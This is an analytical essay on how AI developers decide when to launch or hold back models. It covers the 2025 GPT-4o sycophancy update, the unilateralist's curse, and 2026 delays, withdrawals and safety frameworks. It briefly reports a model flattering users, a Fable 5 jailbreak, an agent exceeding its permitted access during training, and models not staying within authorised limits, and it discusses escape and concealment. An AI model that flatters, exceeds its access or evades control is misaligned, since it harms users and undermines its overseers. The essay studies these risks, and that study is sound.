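On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

OpenAI combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers like those that users had given a thumbs-up. People often approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

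Before the launch, the new version did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, thought its behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about tone and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its launch checks did not include a test for it. The company went ahead on the basis of the favourable results despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

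The user trial was a poor check for flattery because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then judged it partly by users' approval. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well on both. The testers' impressions were vague, but they did not depend on users' approval.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. OpenAI could undo the error because it was watching for trouble and still had the old model.

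The case is good evidence about judgement but weak evidence about haste, because OpenAI's account mentions no deadline or rival. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* takes the missing test and the testers' warnings as signs that OpenAI released the update prematurely. They do show that OpenAI launched it without adequate evidence, but a company can do that without being in a hurry. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, and that may explain the decision just as well as competition would.

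OpenAI has since said it will block launches over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the metrics look good. A similar rule would have helped Boisjoly, whose evidence was mostly what he had seen when inspecting used boosters. But both cases are famous because the doubters were right. Nobody has published how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be harmless. If testers feel uneasy before most launches, their doubts are weak evidence of a problem, but still a reason to spend a few days finding out what is bothering them.

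### The unilateralist's curse

When several developers can launch, a harmful launch requires only one of them to judge badly. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem in a group where each member can take a step that affects everyone. The members all want what is best for everyone and differ only in their estimates of what the step would do. If the step is harmful, most of them will probably see that. But the member with the most favourable estimate decides the outcome, because the others cannot stop that member from acting.

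If each of N developers has an independent chance p of wrongly judging a launch safe, the chance that at least one of them launches is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of mistakenly launching a harmful system, the chance that at least one does so is 41 per cent. Each developer can truthfully say that it is 90 per cent reliable, even though the overall risk is about four times its own error rate.

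Less time for reflection makes each developer more likely to err, which greatly raises the chance that at least one of them makes a harmful launch. If the chance of error for each of five developers rises from 10 to 20 per cent, the chance of a harmful launch rises to 67 per cent. In the medical experiment, wrong answers rose from about 35 per cent under low time pressure to 59 per cent under high pressure. If haste raised each developer's 10 per cent chance of error in the same proportion, to nearly 17 per cent, the five would produce a harmful launch about 60 per cent of the time. Launch decisions are very different from medical quizzes, so this only illustrates how a moderate loss of accuracy adds up across developers.

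The original model treats each estimate as the launch's true value plus a random error. Suppose the launch would do one unit of harm and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. Each developer then has a 16 per cent chance of thinking the launch beneficial, and there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one of five will. If haste doubles the standard deviation, these figures rise to 31 and 84 per cent. If careful study halves it instead, they fall to 2 and 11 per cent. In all three cases the developers are as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful.

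### When developers share their mistakes

Real developers' errors are correlated because they use similar tests, read the same research and hire from one another. The table compares three cases in which each of five developers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a launch safe. In the middle row, a flaw in a shared test misleads all five 5 per cent of the time, and separate mistakes account for the rest of each developer's 10 per cent.

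| Source of the errors | At least one developer launches | A majority would vote to launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All separate | 41% | 0.9% |
| About half shared | 28% | 5% |
| All shared | 10% | 10% |

Shared errors make a harmful launch less likely, because the developers' mistakes coincide instead of creating five separate chances of going wrong. But they also make agreement much less reassuring, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that every developer has made. When the developers' errors are separate, a vote almost removes the danger.

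Pressure can make one group's judgement depend on another's when the two should be independent. NASA's Hardy said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. This gave the contractor a veto, which should have protected the crew if one organisation was too optimistic. But Thiokol's managers changed their advice after hearing what NASA thought, and NASA then took that advice as confirmation. An outside evaluator who depends on an AI developer for access could weaken a launch decision in the same way.

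### What developers could do about the curse

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity". When any member of a group can act alone, each should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards action.

Developers who disagree about whether to launch can share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This addresses the disagreement directly, but it takes time, and rivals may not want to reveal what they know. Each developer can also ask what it would believe if it knew its own estimate of the value of launching was the most favourable, since only then does its decision make a difference. In one published example, a lone decision-maker should act whenever its estimate is above zero. With two decision-makers, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, an estimate of at least 1, where 1 is the typical size of an error. A hurried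 developer can make this adjustment without talking to anybody, though it needs some idea of how many others could launch.

Developers could also keep their own opinions and let a group decide, by following existing laws or holding a majority vote. If a real vote is impossible, each could launch only if it thinks most of the others would approve. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on guidelines.

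AI developers may be a poor choice of voters. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to carry it out, so a vote among those who can act leaves out many of the sceptics. Including everyone the decision affects would address this but take far longer to organise.

Requiring unanimity would create the opposite problem. If a launch is safe and each of five developers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, at least one will block it 41 per cent of the time. An agreement to pause has a similar weakness, because one developer that misjudges the danger can break it for the others.

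The main objection to conformity is that progress has often come from people who defied their peers. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most others with access presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember the successful rebels better than the harmful ones, and that past societies may have been too conformist for other reasons. Their reply is stronger when a launch can't be undone. If a dissenter is right to launch but waits, the world usually gets the benefit later, but a mistaken launch may leave no chance to recover. The exception would be a catastrophe that only the launch could prevent.

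### Choosing a system's aims in a hurry

A launch can also go wrong when the system does what its developer intended but the developer intended the wrong thing. The GPT-4o update is a small example. Rewarding users' approval seemed reasonable, but the resulting model pursued approval at the expense of users' interests. OpenAI replaced that model within days, but if a system were powerful enough to resist correction, or if its owners used it to suppress all opposition, the aims it had at launch might last indefinitely.

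The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity should first reduce the risks to its survival and then take its time deciding what kind of future it wants, before doing anything irreversible. He calls this period the long reflection. William MacAskill warns in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that advanced AI could lock in the values of whoever controls it. Past generations were often confident about moral views that now seem terrible, and for much of history most people accepted slavery. If any of those generations had been able to make its values permanent, later ones could not have corrected them. We have little reason to think our generation is the first without such errors.

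The calculation for a single developer also extends to this kind of waiting. Suppose the aims that people would choose today would achieve 60 per cent of the value that the future could have, and a century of reflection would raise this to 80 per cent. If the risk of extinction during that century is 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving it, and the expected value of waiting is 72 per cent, so waiting is clearly better. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, the expected value falls to 29 per cent, and choosing now is better. Nobody knows the real values of the 60 and 80 per cent figures. Almost nobody now alive would live to the end of the century, so someone who counts only existing people would reject the plan.

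Some doubt that humanity could carry out a long reflection. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that preventing everyone from taking irreversible steps for so long would require something like a world government, which risks permanent control. People may also still disagree after reflecting, and they learn about values partly by living in different ways, which a cautious authority might restrict. MacAskill himself thinks the full version is unlikely and treats it as an ideal that the world could approach by keeping its options open.

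Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that the AI could do much of the reflecting. Under his plan, called coherent extrapolated volition, the system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be and had developed further together. It would act where these wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. The more narrowly an action would steer the future, the more agreement it would need. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving a few programmers power over everyone's future, and to allow for moral progress that the programmers could not foresee. The plan would also give rival developers less to fight about, since each would be launching a system with the same aims.

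A developer in a hurry who adopted the proposal would still have to decide whose wishes count, how to predict them and how much agreement is enough, even though nobody would have to settle the hard moral questions before the launch. Different answers could produce very different futures. People's wishes might diverge as they learned more. Even if they converged, the result might appal everyone now alive, who would have no easy way to tell moral progress from a fault in the program. Nobody knows how to build such a system, and Yudkowsky later advised against attempting anything so complicated with the first advanced AI.

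A rushed developer would do better to give its system a limited task and make sure people can change its aims later. That preserves the chance to reflect, as long as the system accepts correction. It also makes the system obey whoever has the authority to correct it, and a developer that launches in a hurry may decide who that is without consulting anyone else.

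## Delays, staged releases and withdrawals in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back in 2026. Their decisions can be used to test a claim often made by chief executives who launch early, that competition left them no choice. If that were true, leading companies would never hold a model back voluntarily, or would lose their position when they did. Several of the decisions to hold models back followed incidents during testing, especially the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

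| Decision | When | Length | Who decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos held back from general release | February to June | About four months | Anthropic |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 taken offline | 12 to 30 June | 18 days | US Commerce Department |
| Some training of the latest models paused | Announced 18 August | Two weeks | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra launched with its strongest cyber functions restricted | From 3 September | Open-ended | OpenAI |
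| Training of the most capable models paused, GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Late September | Open-ended | OpenAI |
| Start of the next model's training postponed | November to January | At least six weeks | Anthropic |
| General release of new frontier models on hold | Announced 30 November | Until safeguards against misuse improve | Anthropic |

### Four months with Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos models in February but did not offer one to the public until June. Amodei said the company was waiting for stronger safeguards against cyberattacks (reported in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). In the meantime, it used a staged release, announcing Claude Mythos Preview in April and giving access to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase (Big Technology, *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*).

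According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, letting anyone with a credit card use the model would have given attackers previously unknown flaws in nearly all the world's software, including every major operating system and browser. Anthropic held the model back so that defenders could find and repair those flaws first. When it published the model's test results, the company stated that its safety framework did not require it to do so.

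Anthropic kept selling its older models, and its rivals kept releasing new ones. Meta launched Muse Spark a day after the Mythos announcement. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) reports that Muse Spark ranked fourth on a combined index of AI ability, just behind Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic was already selling. On a hard programming test, Mythos scored 77.8 per cent and the best rival model scored 57.7. Those figures are Anthropic's own, but they suggest that it had a real lead that it could lose.

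Amodei wrote on X on 21 October that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." He gave no figure for lost revenue, and he was defending his company against Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, so he had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large. Four months is also an upper limit on the added delay, because Anthropic would have spent part of that time on ordinary testing whatever the model could do. A company that keeps a model from customers can still use it in its own research, and if it does, it gives up sales but not necessarily its technical lead.

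Some observers doubted that safety was the whole reason. Big Technology asked whether "most dangerous" had become a way of saying "most powerful", and whether talk of danger was hiding a shortage of computing power. R&D World thought a shortage had probably contributed. OpenAI had closed its video generator Sora in March, partly to free processors for other work, and Anthropic had stopped customers from using their subscriptions with some outside software in early April. Anthropic's chatbot had been down for about 27 hours over 90 days, an availability of 98.73 per cent.

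thezvi, by contrast, accepted Anthropic's account because the company had published examples of the flaws and persuaded the largest technology and security firms to take part, and because a bluff would quickly have backfired. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* also described the cautious release as plausibly justified. I don't think these explanations exclude each other. But if Anthropic lacked the computers to serve the public in April, it gave up fewer sales by holding the model back than it appears, and the case is weaker evidence that a company will put safety ahead of sales.

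### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with added safeguards for public use. Anthropic launched both in June, and within days the US government ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company received the order at 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order.

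The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, called the order the first known use of American export controls of its kind.

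The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The warning came from a partner that CNN identified as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Officials were also angry about the launch itself. President Trump had recently ordered a supposedly voluntary system of government oversight for such models, and Anthropic released Fable 5 before the office that could have approved it existed, as The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports.

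Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. Internal and external testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, and none had found a method that defeated them broadly. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow weakness, nobody could launch anything. More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls, partly because defenders were losing a good tool.

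In April Anthropic withheld Mythos because the model was exceptionally good at finding flaws, and in June it said that what the jailbreak revealed was commonplace. Both claims can be true, since a narrow jailbreak may expose only a small part of what a model can do. But outsiders had to rely heavily on Anthropic for both judgements, and each suited the company's position at the time.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users began regaining access the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter that blocks the technique Amazon's researchers had found. A government testing centre reviewed the filter first. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, help write standards for future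 models and report malicious activity to the government.

NDTV Profit called the shutdown commercially costly but gave no figure, and it cited critics who thought the shutdown had given Chinese developers time to catch up. OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, faced a similar restriction that month. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, but it warned that this should not become normal practice.

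Anthropic had no lawful alternative, so the case is not evidence of voluntary restraint. It does show that a leading company can lose its best products for two and a half weeks and recover. Less than five months later Anthropic completed the largest public share offering on record.

### OpenAI's pauses and the two Astras

In August, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning that was meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. The pause lasted two weeks and was narrower than headlines suggested. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

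Six days after that run began, OpenAI started releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had just classed as its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers received the full functions. Most customers could therefore buy the new model before OpenAI had solved the hardest safety problem. A developer loses much less revenue this way than by withholding the whole model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but the public model still has the dangerous ability. Safety then depends on users not getting around the restrictions, and somebody had found a way around Fable 5's within days.

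In late September, OpenAI paused training, testing and other use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had exceeded its permitted access during a training run on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer. The Wall Street Journal then reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

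OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is better evidence of restraint than the August pause, because the company set no end date and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* pointed out in September that each new capability can help a company justify its next round of funding. But OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, and business customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so a company that cared only about revenue might also have shelved GPT-6.1.

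The September pause also addressed the danger of incidents while a model is being trained or tested. Withholding a model from the public doesn't reduce this danger if the developer goes on training and testing it as before. The models in the year's worst incidents were being tested at the time, and some had never been on sale.

### Anthropic's postponed training run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. According to an Associated Press report on WPXI, he delayed it to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. He said that no particular incident prompted the decision and that the delay would be longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals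 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that the security work was mainly to protect the model's weights.

Anthropic put the general release of new frontier models on hold because its safeguards were not yet strong enough to prevent misuse, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei wrote of "costly delays" to launches inside and outside the company, but Anthropic had kept updating its Mythos and Fable models in recent months.

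Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, six weeks is half its lead. The real loss is probably smaller, because work done during the delay could make the later stages faster or the model better. Anthropic continued small-scale research during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), so the model may start from better methods in January than it would have in November. Computers that aren't pretraining the model can also do other work.

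The transfer of staff may set Anthropic back more than the delay. Mynavi News reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and that more than 100 others were to follow. They will still be away from their old teams after January. A transfer on this scale is also harder to fake than a date, because hundreds of colleagues would know if it had not happened.

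A developer may hold a model back for reasons other than danger. In August Anthropic disclosed an internal system, "Model 2", that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company was not slowing development broadly, even though it had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, and Mythos 5 scored 50.3. Anthropic may have thought Model 2 too dangerous to sell, or feared that it would speed up rivals, or built it for internal work, in which case the company gave up very little by not releasing it.

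### Can outsiders tell whether a delay is real?

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, makes the best case for suspicion. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Meanwhile, the products it was selling arrived on time. It released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called for a slowdown, and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

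The best evidence of an actual delay comes from Anthropic's S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. According to Tech Trenches, which quotes the filing of 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". Anthropic said it did this to better protect the weights from theft, and it listed the delay among the risks to its business. Because a false statement in an S-1 can bring lawsuits and penalties, Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably delayed something.

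The filing supports the rest of Amodei's account less strongly, because a risk warning does not prove that Anthropic would otherwise have been ready in November or that safety was the only obstacle. The quoted passage also mentions security but not alignment, and Amodei gave the two equal weight five weeks later. He may have been describing work that Anthropic added in the meantime, or presenting a security project more favorably.

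The share price also doesn't show whether investors thought the delay would cost Anthropic much. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, but a major index was adding the company at the close of trading, so funds that follow the index had to buy. Anyone who had read the filing had already known about the delay for five weeks.

Fable 5.2 is harder to reconcile with a hold on new frontier models. Anthropic may have begun the hold after releasing it, or may have counted it as an update to an existing model. But an update can also make a system more capable, and a company that decides for itself which models count as new can release nearly any model it wants without breaking its promise.

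A report of 24 November said that staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their unreleased models could be released safely. Such doubts would make it less likely that the companies held the models back only for publicity, but they don't show that the models were dangerous. Employees who doubt a model may also be the ones who have spent longest looking for its faults.

Mowshowitz takes a middle position on thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by circumstances in ways outsiders can't easily see. I find this more convincing than the view that the delays were just for show. Companies can have commercial reasons for a decision and still give something up. The sceptics are right, however, that nobody outside a company can say how much it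 gave up.

### How much choice competition left

In 2026 Anthropic held Mythos back when its own rules did not require it to, and OpenAI shelved a model weeks before its planned release. Both remained among the leaders, which contradicts the claim that a leading company can't delay without falling behind. Both had also made such choices before 2026. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic finished the first Claude but held it back for further safety testing, and about three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but the company recovered.

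The year's evidence better supports the more modest claim that competition limits how long a company will wait. Of the 2026 holds that have ended, the longest lasted about four months, at a company that believed it was several months ahead. Postponing the training run will use up six weeks of a lead that Amodei puts at no more than a few months. None of these companies accepted a delay that was certain to leave it far behind. These delays resemble the pause that Bostrom favours, in which the leader uses part of its lead for precautions, but they give no assurance that a company would wait two years if a model needed that much work.

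Other companies kept releasing new models. xAI released Grok 4.6 in August, a few days before OpenAI announced its first pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay reposted by Freedom Bunker. Twelve days after the last Gemini release, Anthropic announced that it was holding back its own new models, which suggests that competition still left it a choice.

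Two other companies showed some caution. Google announced the first Gemini 4 model in September with restricted access, Business Today reported. Mark Zuckerberg said the same month that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat, although he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Muse Spark had ranked only fourth in April, so Meta's delay suggests that a company without a lead may also decide it can wait, though one announcement by its chief executive is weak evidence.

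The 2022 decision also shows that a developer's choice to hold back may not help the rest of the world if the benefit depends on others waiting too. Amodei wanted to avoid setting off a race to build larger and more dangerous systems, but the race began anyway when OpenAI launched. He later said he suspected the decision was right, but called it "not totally clear-cut".

### What a developer can undo

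Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because customers reached the model through services that it and its partners controlled. Somebody had also reported the problem within days, and a new filter could correct it because the fault lay in the safeguards around the model. Anthropic had begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a policy some customers disliked. This let it look for people who had used the technique, but it could not take back anything they had learned.

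The possibility of withdrawal lowers the launch risk by the share of catastrophes that it would prevent. If the risk is p when nothing can be undone, and withdrawal would come in time in a fraction v of the cases that would otherwise end in catastrophe, the remaining risk is

p × (1 − v)

If v is 60 per cent, a risk of 10 per cent falls to 4 per cent, which is as large an improvement as the hypothetical laboratory expected from six months of testing. But v depends on how quickly people notice a problem, agree on what to do and act. It may be high when a few customers are misusing a model for fraud, but it is close to zero when a system does its damage in an hour or conceals what it is doing until nobody can stop it.

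A staged release can protect people for longer than a withdrawal if the early stages are used to make the world less vulnerable. Suppose the Mythos partners repaired a tenth of the remaining flaws each week. About 39 per cent would be left after the nine weeks between the April announcement and the public launch in June, and about 7 per cent by the end of September. The rate is invented, but it illustrates why delaying the public launch was worth more with 50 partners making repairs than it would have been if nobody could use the model. The repairs will still protect people after other companies build similar systems, when secrecy no longer does.

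In October, only eight months after Anthropic held back Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws, the company said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at this. Anyone can download GLM-5.3's weights, so attackers would still have most of that ability even if Anthropic withdrew every Mythos model.

Restricted access can fail too. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. A developer can close the account of an intruder who is using its service, but it can't stop one who has copied the weights from removing the filters and retraining the model to drop whatever restraint remains. Because no later decision can reverse a theft, a delay to secure the weights is unusually valuable, provided it comes before the model exists.

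Withdrawing a system also does not undo the work it has already done, even inside a laboratory. Freedom Bunker notes that Claude now writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its own systems. If Anthropic discovered a serious fault in one of its models, it could withdraw the model from internal use the same day, but the code the model had written would still be running, perhaps in the software that trains and monitors the next model.

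## Setting the conditions for launch in advance

A developer that may be unable to undo a launch can at least decide in advance what evidence it will require. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did this for Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, before any large trial had produced results. In June it announced that a vaccine would have to cut cases by at least half, and in early October it published its requirement for a median of two months' observation. Pfizer had hoped for an answer by the end of October, just before a presidential election, and President Trump called the October rule a "political hit job". The FDA kept the rule, and Pfizer applied for authorisation on 20 November with the required data.

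The regulators set the standard before they knew the results, so nobody could fit it to an outcome they wanted. When the pressure came, they only had to decide whether the vaccine met the standard. A rule made in advance also keeps the burden of proof from shifting, as it did among Thiokol's managers in one evening.

The drawback is that people write such rules before they understand the system. Karnofsky accepts this for "if-then commitments", in which a company promises safeguards if its models reach a certain ability. He would judge companies partly by how often they revise these commitments. But a company can also loosen a rule because it is about to break it. One remedy would be to apply stricter rules immediately, and looser ones only to models whose training has not begun.

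### What the rule has to settle

Suppose a laboratory decides in January that if a model can break into a well-defended company network without help, it will not release the model until outside testers have tried for 1,000 hours to get past its safeguards and failed. Both the trigger and the testing requirement are specific enough that staff would struggle to argue their way around them in June. A vaguer trigger, such as "significant cyber ability", would leave staff to argue just before the launch about whether the model met it.

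The laboratory should also decide in January what would count as an emergency. If a pandemic might justify an early launch, the laboratory could require a public health agency to confirm the danger before the exception applies. Otherwise the people who most want to launch will decide whether there is an emergency.

Someone outside the launch team has to judge whether the model has met the conditions, and there has to be a penalty for breaking the rule. In the earlier race with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, where victory is worth 1, the follower could gain almost 0.3 by skimping on safety while the leader took full precautions. A penalty of more than 0.3 removes that temptation if cheating is always detected. If it is detected only half the time, the penalty has to exceed 0.6.

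OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks models' abilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and ties the safeguards it requires to those abilities. A model with "High" ability in one of these areas could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" ability could open up new routes, and needs safeguards during development too. Under the full *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends which safeguards to require, but the final decision rests with the company's leaders, who have a strong interest in launching and are overseen by a board committee.

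### The exceptions for competition

The April 2025 framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical ability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI has to confirm that the rival has done this, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework.

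OpenAI justifies the clause by arguing that its safeguards prevent less harm once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere. This argument works well for misuse, because a criminal who can already use an unguarded model gains little from a second one, but it works badly for loss of control, because each system could escape by itself. If the rival's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and OpenAI adds another with the same independent risk, the total rises to 19 per cent. The condition about overall risk should then prevent OpenAI from using the clause, but OpenAI would assess that risk itself, just after a rival had launched.

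In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. By 2024 the policy had an exception much like OpenAI's. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now publishes safety goals and regular risk reports instead. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

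Critics reply that the exception applies exactly when the rule is needed. A company with no close rival loses little by waiting, so it hardly needs a rule to make it wait. Amodei describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a "significant lead" unusual. And, as with the unilateralist's curse, one careless developer's launch would excuse all the others from waiting.

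Anthropic's best defence is that a promise it would break under pressure is worth little, and that withdrawing the promise was more honest than keeping it. The company also held models back in 2026 without the promise in place. But outsiders can no longer hold Anthropic to that promise, and can only hope that it keeps making cautious choices.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

In a safety case, the developer makes a claim, such as that a model cannot cause a catastrophe while employees use it. The developer then breaks this claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so that a critic can look for the weakest. The developer has to show that the system is safe, and a lack of bad test results is not enough.

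Altman said that OpenAI now prepares safety cases before some reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model much more capable (Business Today, *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness*). He said that older frameworks focused on finished models, and that companies now need to examine models during development too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in a sealed environment, use by employees, and wider release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research it has no live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models test the sealed environment by trying to break out of it.

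Early reviews relieve commercial pressure because it is easier to postpone a training run than to hold back a finished model that customers are expecting. They do not relieve pressure from rivals, and the company still both writes the case and judges it. The post states only that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with its internal safety group.

A safety case can also be a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Its safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for some thirty years. An AI company that has launched ten models without a disaster could easily assume that the eleventh is safe for the same reason.

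### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's September essay proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether the company followed its stated practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Six METR researchers have had such access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. OpenAI has made the same commitment.

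A company that doesn't know what its rival is doing may assume the worst and hurry. Evaluators working inside both companies could tell each that the other was keeping an agreement. They would also already know the system by the final weeks before launch, when outside testers have usually had to start learning about it from scratch. They would need to report on safety practices without revealing which company was ahead, because that information can make a race worse.

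Evaluators can find a problem and still be unable to stop a launch. On thezvi, Mowshowitz thinks the promise to give evaluators employee-like access has already weakened, because even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, questions the evaluators' independence, arguing that the likely auditors belong to a movement tied to Anthropic by money and personal relationships. It gives no example of a biased finding, but rivals would have more reason to trust evaluators chosen by a public body.

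### Waiting before a model builds its successor

Anthropic has also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will use that model for safety and alignment work but not for research on more capable models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models and to let a qualified agency extend it, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would stop AI research from speeding itself up faster than people could study the results.

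The table shows how many generations of models a company could build in a year if each had to wait before helping with the next.

| Time to build one generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

These figures exaggerate the effect on slow development, because staff could keep working with the previous model during the wait. But they show why a fixed wait is useful against runaway progress. However quickly a company can build a model, a 90-day wait limits it to about four generations a year, while Anthropic's 14-day wait would limit it to about 26.

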